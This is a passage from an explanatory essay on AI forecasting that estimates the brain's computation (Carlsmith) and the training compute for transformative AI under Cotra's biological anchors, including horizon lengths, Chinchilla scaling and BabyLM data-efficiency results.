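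AI Impacts reached a higher figure from the same kind of evidence. A standard test of how well supercomputers communicate has them search through a network, and AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in such a search. The brain would make 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 of these steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, mostly because they rely on different machines and measures of communication. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate closely and gave them little weight.

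### A ceiling from the brain's energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for some kinds of computation. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory into one. That lowers the memory's entropy, or disorder, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. According to Landauer's principle, the minimum energy is

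*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing 20 joules a second by this amount gives a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

To convert bit erasures into FLOP, Carlsmith also had to assume that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. In that case, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough. The figure falls to about 10^21 if the brain's operations resemble arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, since replacing two such numbers with one erases eight bits. It would fall to 10^19 if each operation erased about 500 bits, as present-day circuits do when they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

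Neither premise follows from Landauer's principle. A computer can in theory avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Michael Frank, who works on such reversible computers, told Carlsmith that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

Other experts thought the brain was far too wasteful with energy. A single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times *kT*. One molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, releases about 25 *kT*, and 20 watts is enough for only about 2 × 10^20 molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this kind of argument more persuasive than the one based on erased bits. But it relies on a judgement about the brain's hardware, so the ceiling is less certain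 than one set by a law of physics.

### Dendrites and detailed models of the retina

The best evidence for a requirement well above 10^17 comes from attempts to predict what individual neurons do. Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, combine signals in complicated ways and can produce their own spikes. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

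In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the model's voltage and spikes accurately. Such a network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so imitating 10^11 neurons this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the extra complexity seems to come from those receptors.

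Carlsmith took the result seriously but doubted that the brain's tasks require so much computation. Beniaguev and colleagues had described their network as an upper bound and expected that a smaller one might work. They also required it to match the neuron's voltage and the timing of each spike very precisely, which may be unnecessary. And a system that is hard to predict, such as a hurricane, isn't necessarily doing computation that anyone can use. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. This would be a good test, though Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

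The energy estimates are another check on the figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. To reach it, the brain would have to get the equivalent of 10 FLOP from every molecule of ATP, but Christiano thought it got at most 0.1.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that adding one input takes 1 FLOP and applying a threshold to a sum takes 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP per step. If ten branches each apply a threshold to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so there can't be more thresholds than inputs, and the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

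The argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only for inputs that arrive, and at one spike a second per input, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond. Computing 100 extra thresholds every millisecond would therefore increase the computation a hundredfold or more. The thresholds would still take only a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, which is within his range. Dendrites would have to do something much more elaborate to push the estimate far beyond that range.

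Newer models of the retina also give higher estimates. The retina does more than detect edges and motion, as Moravec had conceded it might. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Two artificial networks, published in 2017 and 2019, predict the spikes of the cells that feed the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimated that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

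Much of that computation could be an artefact of how researchers built the networks, since nobody had shown that they needed to be so large. The 2019 network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 retinal cells viewing a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2 identifies objects in much larger colour images with half as much computation. It must do some of the retina's work to do this, so copying the retina's exact output probably takes more computation than doing its job. Scaling from these networks to a million cells was also guesswork, and the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, as it was for Moravec.

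### The best guess and the evidence behind it

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he is a philosopher by training. The experts he interviewed weren't a representative sample, and he thought his way of finding them probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Several told him that opinions depend partly on gut feeling and on the tradition in which a scientist trained.

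Neuroscientists couldn't decisively test these estimates. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked measurements of how the worm's neurons respond to their inputs, which seemed to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The same gap is much larger for the human brain.

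Better instruments are beginning to address this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, an update of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, covers the field's progress since 2008, including new microscopes for mapping tissue and ways of controlling neurons with light. The field is still small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide. More complete maps should narrow the range for the number of synapses, and better recordings would show which neuron models are good enough. The recordings matter more for estimates of the brain's computation, because the choice of neuron model changes the total by a factor of 10,000 or more, while the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

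If 10^15 FLOP/s is about right, computers had passed the brain in raw speed well before 2020. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that year, above the entire spike-based range, but nobody had software to make it match a person. Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate as one input to her calculation of training compute.

### Memory and bandwidth

All these figures apply only if a computer can store the numbers it needs and fetch them in time. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses would take 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. One byte is probably more than a synapse's strength requires, since measurements suggest about five bits or fewer, but synapses may also hold other information that matters for learning. A V100 has about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, so storing all the synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which would cost $30 million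 to $300 million at about $10,000 each. Together they would perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. If a program kept a number for every synapse, memory would therefore determine the price of the machine, and most of its processing capacity would go unused.

Cheaper, slower storage wouldn't solve the problem, because the program also has to read the numbers quickly. Each time a spike arrives at a synapse, the program must read that synapse's strength. At 10^14 arrivals a second, the middle of the range, it must read about 10^14 bytes a second. A single V100 can do 10^14 FLOP/s but reads only 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so even with unlimited storage it would spend about 99% of its time waiting for data. The brain largely avoids this delay because it stores each synapse's strength at the synapse, where the spike arrives.

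## Why might training take more computation than one brain uses?

Training a network takes far more computation than using it once. Brains also take years to learn, so forecasters can estimate how much computation a person's brain does while growing up and ask whether a machine would need more. Their answers depend largely on how they explain why today's networks need so much more experience than children do.

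### Six operations per parameter per token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main stage of training, a program feeds the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes an error called the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Large models are trained this way on trillions of tokens.

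On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The way back costs twice as much, as *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, shows for a single layer of a network. One calculation finds how the loss depends on the numbers entering the layer, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer before. Another finds how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters. Each takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so the total is 6. For a network with *N* parameters and *T* training tokens,

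training compute ≈ 6*NT*, and the cost of using the network ≈ 2*N* per token.

A network with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Processing one token afterwards takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so training takes 6 × 10^13 times as much computation. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens. It does not depend on the size of the network, because a larger network needs proportionally more computation both to train and to use.

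The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the step in which a network relates each token to the others in the passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper introducing GPT-3, reports that attention usually took less than 10% of the computation in the models it examined. That share grows with the length of the passage. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters used.

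Image classifiers follow the same pattern. Training ResNet-152, Carlsmith's example, took a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture. If its backward pass also takes twice as much computation as its forward pass, the network processed roughly 300 million pictures during training, counting repeats.

### The computation in one upbringing

Cotra calculated the lifetime anchor by multiplying Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), her rough figure for the time a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 10^24 FLOP. It needs no extra factor of three for learning, because a brain learns while it works and Carlsmith's range allows for that. That range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The length of an upbringing matters much less than the uncertainty in the brain's FLOP/s, since stopping at age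 16 only halves the total.

Cotra thought a machine would probably need more than this, so she raised the median by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10^27 FLOP. She then adjusted for the amounts companies could already afford. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if a run of that size or somewhat larger could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the distribution and moved its median to about 10^28 FLOP.

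The correction is based on evidence, though only about methods companies knew at the time. The thousandfold increase is harder to defend. One of Cotra's reasons for it was an analogy with other technologies. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought training a network was more like manufacturing an invention than running one.

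Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected that Cotra's factor counts the same inefficiency twice. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he supposed that a computer performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Running at 10^15 FLOP/s, it would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts. Expressing the brain's computation in FLOP/s therefore already accounts for the computer's lower efficiency, and nobody would multiply the 200 kilowatts by another thousand on the grounds that human inventions are generally wasteful. Byrnes is right about hardware. But Cotra's factor also covers the possibility that engineers have worse learning methods than the brain, which converting neurons to FLOP/s doesn't account for.

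Her strongest reason was the amount of data that networks were using. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read without a break. By a similar estimate, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar trained on 10,000.

A network can train on more than a lifetime of data, however, and still use less computation than a brain does in a lifetime. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so by the rule above its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the lifetime anchor. At human reading speed it would run at about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. It trained on about 100 lifetimes of data, and training takes about three times as much compute as running on the same data, so the total is about 0.3 of a lifetime. If a transformative network had to run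 at the brain's rate and still needed 100 lifetimes of data, the total would be several hundred lifetimes. Cotra also pointed out that larger networks tend to need more data, so a tenfold increase in running compute raises training compute about a hundredfold.

### How much language children and networks need

An English-speaking child hears about 10 million words a year, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the most a child is likely to have heard by age three at 30 to 40 million words.

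| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | at most 30–40 million words |
| Young person by adolescence | about 100 million words |
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| The trillion-parameter example above | 20 trillion tokens |

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so the last row is about 150,000 times the number of words an adolescent has heard. This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because a network trained on that much text also learns more facts, in more languages, than any person knows. A fairer test is to train networks on only as many words as a child hears and see what they learn.

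Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research contest, has had entrants train language models on at most 100 million or 10 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, on the first contest, reported that language models usually train on three or four orders of magnitude more words than children receive, and still do worse than people on many tests. In the third contest, new network designs and training objectives worked best (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Many entrants tried presenting the data in a helpful order, which was less effective. The organisers also found 100 million words too few for models to become reliably good at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. They cited earlier work in which the parts of a network needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5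 billion tokens.

Missing sights and sounds may explain some of the shortfall. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of recordings made around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. As the data grew, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than those of models trained on artificial text. A child can see the dog a parent is talking about, but the transcript leaves it out. Adding pictures hasn't yet solved the problem, though. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that the 2026 contest dropped its separate track for models trained on images and text, partly because no entry had beaten the organisers' own models.

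These small models also use very little computation. One of the organisers' models in the third contest had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting ten passes through the data. By the 6*NT* rule, its training took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 20 minutes. A child might therefore learn more from the same words partly by doing far more computation on each one.

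In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested how far extra computation can replace data. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and set no limit on computation. Simply repeating the data or enlarging the network eventually made the results worse, because the network fitted peculiarities of its training text that didn't carry over to new text. They got better results by penalizing large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, and by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result their method could reach with infinite computation.

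That gain is useful but closes only a small part of a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. Known methods can't yet produce an adult's abilities from the number of words a child encounters, however much computation they use. Repetition alone helps only briefly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly.

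Frank's comparison suggests that children and networks also improve differently. He analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to some power. If every hour of speech were equally useful, the power would be 1 and the odds would double when age doubled. He estimated powers between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. A child who needed to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it may, a few years later, repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times.

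Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and they showed no such acceleration. The models and the children had similar words to learn from, so the difference probably comes from the learner or from parts of childhood that transcripts omit. Young brains mature, and children use words they already know to work out new ones. Frank's study fits statistical curves and can't separate these causes.

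Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, proposes an explanation that doesn't assume the brain has a special learning method. By the scaling rules for today's networks, a network as large as the brain should ideally train for millions of years. Early humans would have died of other causes long before that, so, he argues, evolution favored a huge network with little training. Byrnes (2023), who relays the argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, sees some truth in it. He doubts it explains most of the difference, because he thinks the brain stores much less information than the argument requires and learns too differently for those rules to apply. The experiments show that present methods need far more data than children do, but both explanations of the gap are conjecture.

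### What evolution may have supplied

A newborn's brain has built-in structure that a network with random parameters lacks. Cotra suggested that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the edges of objects, basic physics and the structure of language. If so, the lifetime anchor leaves out the work natural selection did to produce these abilities. Engineers would have to build in equivalent abilities by trial and error, or let the network learn them through extra training. At most, they would have to repeat evolution's whole search, which is the assumption behind the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP.

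The size of the genome limits what a baby can inherit this way. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. The trillion-parameter network in the earlier example would fill 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 2,700 times the size of the genome. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take over 100,000 times the size of the genome. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and a mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. Babies therefore can't inherit anything like a trained network, and most of an adult's detailed knowledge must come from experience.

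However, a small genetic inheritance can still give the brain a valuable head start in learning, even if it stores no knowledge. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, measures of success that could train different parts of the cortex. The essay also describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a system that learns from experience and a second system that steers the first. An inherited tendency to look at faces, for example, might need little genetic information yet give an infant a lot of useful data.

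A genome can be short and still have taken evolution a lot of computation to find. Cotra's genome anchor, for example, assumes a network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. But she supposed that each training trial would have to run for years to show whether a change had helped, much as an animal has to grow up and reproduce before natural selection can favor its genes. Five years at 10^16 FLOP/s is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a billion such trials would take more than 10^33. Her median was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, 3 billion times the lifetime anchor.

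She was sceptical of this anchor too, for two reasons. First, each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, instead of the usual 1 to 100, and nobody knew how to design such a compact network. Second, mouse genomes are as long as ours, so the same reasoning implied that about $2.25 million of computation could train a model with roughly a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power to learn new video games within an hour or so of play. Researchers had tried to build systems that learned new skills that quickly, but hadn't succeeded by 2020.

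Byrnes thinks evolution mostly contributed a good design, such as how to connect the network and how fast each part should learn. He expects a small team could find adequate settings by trial and error. The genome's size is compatible with his view, but doesn't show that those settings are easy to find. Studies of children can't yet settle the question either, because an inherited head start and a better learning method would both make a child learn faster than a network.

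### Experiments before the final run

The 6*NT* rule estimates the computation for one successful training run. Developers usually choose the network's design, the size of each adjustment and the mixture of data by training other networks first. Kim and colleagues, for instance, searched for the best settings at four network sizes. An estimate based on one person's upbringing doesn't count the computation used in failed attempts.

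Developers can limit the computation used for experiments by running small trials. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens needs a hundredth of the computation, so 100 of them use as much as the final run. Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller studies, and he expects that transformative AI could take as few as one or two full-length runs. This works when small networks are a good guide to large ones. For an unfamiliar method they might not be, and several large runs could fail before one succeeds. Experiments certainly add to the total computation, but any specific estimate of how much they would multiply it for a transformative system is a guess.

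Developers can train a network once and copy it, as Moravec expected robot factories to do, which spreads the training computation over many copies. Every new human engineer, by contrast, needs an upbringing of about 10^24 FLOP. If training took 10^28 FLOP and a million copies went to work, each copy's share would be 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of a human upbringing. Copying doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the original network.

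Byrnes notes that training a human brain to be a competent engineer by age 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as that brain then does in a year of work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's estimate that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as running one copy for a year. The ratio for the trillion-parameter network above is about 600,000 if one copy processes three tokens a second all year, so a million copies would use more computation in their first year than training did.

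### A learning method like the brain's

Byrnes bases his main argument on three assumptions that he does not fully believe: human intelligence depends on a learning method fundamentally different from those of present neural networks, people can understand that method, and researchers will eventually discover it. A machine using the method should need about as much data as a person. GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading would then be irrelevant, and so would Cotra's main reason for raising the lifetime anchor.

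He expects the true requirement to be lower than the anchor once engineers have had a few years to improve the programs. For example, the brain might use a ring of 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm, where a programmer could write a single line that computes a sine wave. In 2023 he called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for running a machine with human-level intelligence. His reasoning assumed that such savings would reduce the requirement perhaps a hundredfold, a figure he admitted he did not justify.

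Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what was used to train GPT-3. A single RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, would need about 24 years at its peak speed to do that much computation, and a thousand of them would need nine days if the work could be divided perfectly. Byrnes did not give this total, but he concluded that people might be able to train human-level AI from scratch on ordinary gaming hardware.

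Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because companies could already have paid for a training run of that size, yet nobody had built transformative AI. Byrnes replied that companies could not have run the right algorithm because nobody had discovered it. He saw a more than 25% chance that, once researchers understood the method, industry would use it to train transformative AI in less than ten years, with a run costing under $10 million.

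Children are good evidence that a lifetime of experience is enough for a learner with the right method and the right start. That engineers could discover this method and reproduce whatever part of the start it needs is conjecture, and none of the small language models described above comes close. If Byrnes is right, computers were already fast enough when he wrote, and researchers are missing an idea. Projections of computing power then could not show when transformative AI will arrive and would give little reason to rule out an early date.

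## What would it take to train a network the size of a brain?

Even if engineers never discover how children learn, they could still train an enormous network with existing methods. Cotra gave versions of this plan 65% of the weight in her forecast. She assumed a network that runs on somewhat more computation than a brain, worked out how many parameters it would have, and used measurements on smaller networks to estimate how much experience it would need. Her median estimates of the training computation range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, or from ten million to a hundred trillion times the lifetime anchor.

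### From running compute to parameters

Cotra measures running compute in FLOP per subjective second, a second of experience at human speed. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process that many, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to her report. A model that uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 1,000 times as fast as a person does as much computation per subjective second as a brain.

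Cotra's central figure is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. She told Filan that a transformative model needn't do everything a person can, which might cut the requirement tenfold, but that human designs tend to be about a hundred times worse than evolution's. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate tenfold. Neither comes from measurements of neural networks. Cotra acknowledged that somebody could have made nearly the same argument in 1950, when methods were much worse. She made her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly change it.

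Cotra converted computation to parameters by estimating how much computation the network does with each parameter. In typical designs, one pass through the network takes 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. She expected 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough, since synapses receive up to about two spikes a second, people read about four words a second, and fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

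### The formula and the horizon

Cotra estimates training compute as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α,

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α are constants, which she fitted mainly to OpenAI's 2020 experiments on language models of different sizes. Together, *K* × *P*^α gives the number of data points the network needs. With her central values of about 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α, a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

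*H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point. Cotra defines it as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A program learning to predict text gets feedback after every word, so its horizon can be a second or less. A program learning StarCraft only from wins and losses might play for ten minutes before it gets any feedback. A program learning to run companies based on which ones survive could go years without feedback.

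The horizon is longer when feedback is slow, when luck can hide the effect of a change, and when some important situations are rare. Cotra distinguished noise, which developers can average out by processing more examples at once, from delays they can't avoid. An image classifier that is told only half the time whether it was right needs more pictures, but it can process them in parallel. A robot making coffee has to fetch the pot, boil the water and pour before anyone can judge the result. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but she expected their horizons to be longer. Programs for Atari games in 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, and those for StarCraft in 2020 the next five to ten minutes.

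She divided the possible horizons into three ranges.

| Horizon | Range of *H* | Middle of the range | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

The medians don't quite match the formula. Cotra's central values give 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of one second, so 32 seconds should give about 2 × 10^32. The stated median of 10^31 fits a horizon of one or two seconds, but Epoch AI's guide gives 10^32. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, Cotra warned that her numbers were still in flux. The discrepancy is a factor of about 20, which is small compared with the factor of ten million between the short and long medians.

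### Thirty million years of reading

Even the short-horizon case requires about 32 million years of subjective experience, since 10^31 FLOP at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is 10^15 subjective seconds. That is a million human upbringings, and about 10,000 times as much experience as GPT-3 had in training.

A training run can take much less time than that, because many copies of the network can process different data at the same time. When Filan asked whether training might still take decades once developers could afford it, Cotra answered that with 100 million data points, it is often most effective to process 100,000 at a time and adjust the network only 1,000 times. She thought this would probably work for short and medium horizons. Long horizons are harder because each adjustment can be made only after whole episodes finish. If an episode lasts a subjective year, 1,000 adjustments take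 1,000 years at human speed, so developers would have to run the network about 1,000 times faster than human speed to finish in a year.

Later research on language models gives a check on the short-horizon figure. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. They found that developers should increase network size and data in equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were trained on far too little data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

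By that rule, a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, 300 times as many as the trillion-parameter example in the previous section. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes

6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 10^31 FLOP.

This matches Cotra's median, though the two calculations reach it differently. Her formula uses about two data points per parameter and some 30 FLOP per parameter for each second of experience. The later rule uses ten times as many data points and a fifth as much computation on each. The agreement supports her estimate of what a network this large would need to learn from text, but it doesn't show that a transformative model must be this large, since both calculations start from the same parameter count.

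The check also depends on the 20-token ratio holding for networks nearly 20,000 times larger than the largest in those experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why it might. The part of a model's loss that training can reduce is roughly *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A fixed budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*. Experiments find that *a* and *b* are nearly equal, and in that case the lowest loss comes when

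*D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/*a*),

whatever the budget. If *a* is 0.35 and *B* is 2.85 times *A*, the ratio is 20. Cotra's α of 0.8 instead makes the number of data points per parameter fall slowly as networks grow. Starting from GPT-3's size, a change from 0.8 to 1 would raise the data requirement of a brain-sized network more than fourfold.

### Why the horizon might be much longer

Cotra expected short-horizon training to be enough for much valuable work, such as customer service, scheduling and routine programming. She argued for longer horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to master an unfamiliar job or research field about as efficiently as a person. Standard training is much less efficient, and it had not improved dramatically in decades of use.

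Developers might get around this by using standard training to produce a network with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. But to find out whether a change has improved a network's ability to learn, they have to give the network time to learn something. Natural selection probably improved animals' learning over hundreds of millions of generations, most of them lasting months or years. Cotra took these generation times as a natural first guess for the horizon.

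She also applied the formula to the smaller problem of learning new video games in about an hour. With a horizon of 3,600 seconds, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her estimate of 2020 prices. Nobody had a good reason to spend that much on learning games, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had succeeded. The poor results of meta-learning up to 2020 are therefore compatible with the long-horizon hypothesis, but they are hardly evidence for it.

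Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can judge an action before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to make a difficult decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. Some tasks need less long-term skill than they seem to. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

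Real training would probably combine tasks of many lengths, and a few long ones can dominate the average. If 1% of the data points take a year and the rest take a second, the average is 3.7 days, well into Cotra's medium range. She also tried a model in which a fraction *q* of the data points last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8. She had no evidence about *q* and said she was very uncertain how to combine the lengths.

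### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the 3 × 10^14 parameters with one for each byte of the genome, or 7.5 × 10^8, so its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 10^38. Evolution selected among small genomes, each of which directed the growth of a much larger brain. Engineers might do something similar by training a small network that specifies a large one, and standard training methods could be far more efficient than natural selection was.

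Cotra told Filan that attempts at automated network design didn't seem to have worked very well. She found it more plausible to read the anchor as describing an ordinary brain-sized network than a compact one. Developers would train this network mostly on short tasks, and the genome's size would indicate how many long tasks they had to add. On this view, evolution over many lifetimes left less than a gigabyte of information in the genome, so there may not be much that a network can learn only from year-long trials.

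### The weights

Cotra combined her hypotheses by giving each a probability of being about right. The lifetime anchor's median in this table reflects the lower probability she gave to amounts of training compute that companies could already afford.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
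| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Each hypothesis gives a wide distribution around its median. To find the probability that a given amount of computation would be enough, Cotra multiplied the probability under each hypothesis by its weight and added up the products. The combined distribution, which applies to the methods of 2020, is a broad hump centered at around 10^35 FLOP.

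Cotra set the weights by judgement. She considered the long-horizon hypothesis a cautious default and thought it about 80% likely that the computation it implies, or less, would be enough. She could see how someone might put that probability at a third, but not much lower. She preferred medium horizons because the available shortcuts seemed likely to reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but less likely to reduce it by five or six. The final 10% covers the possibilities that training methods cannot find a transformative network of any size, or that the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith estimated. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but saw no good argument for 50%.

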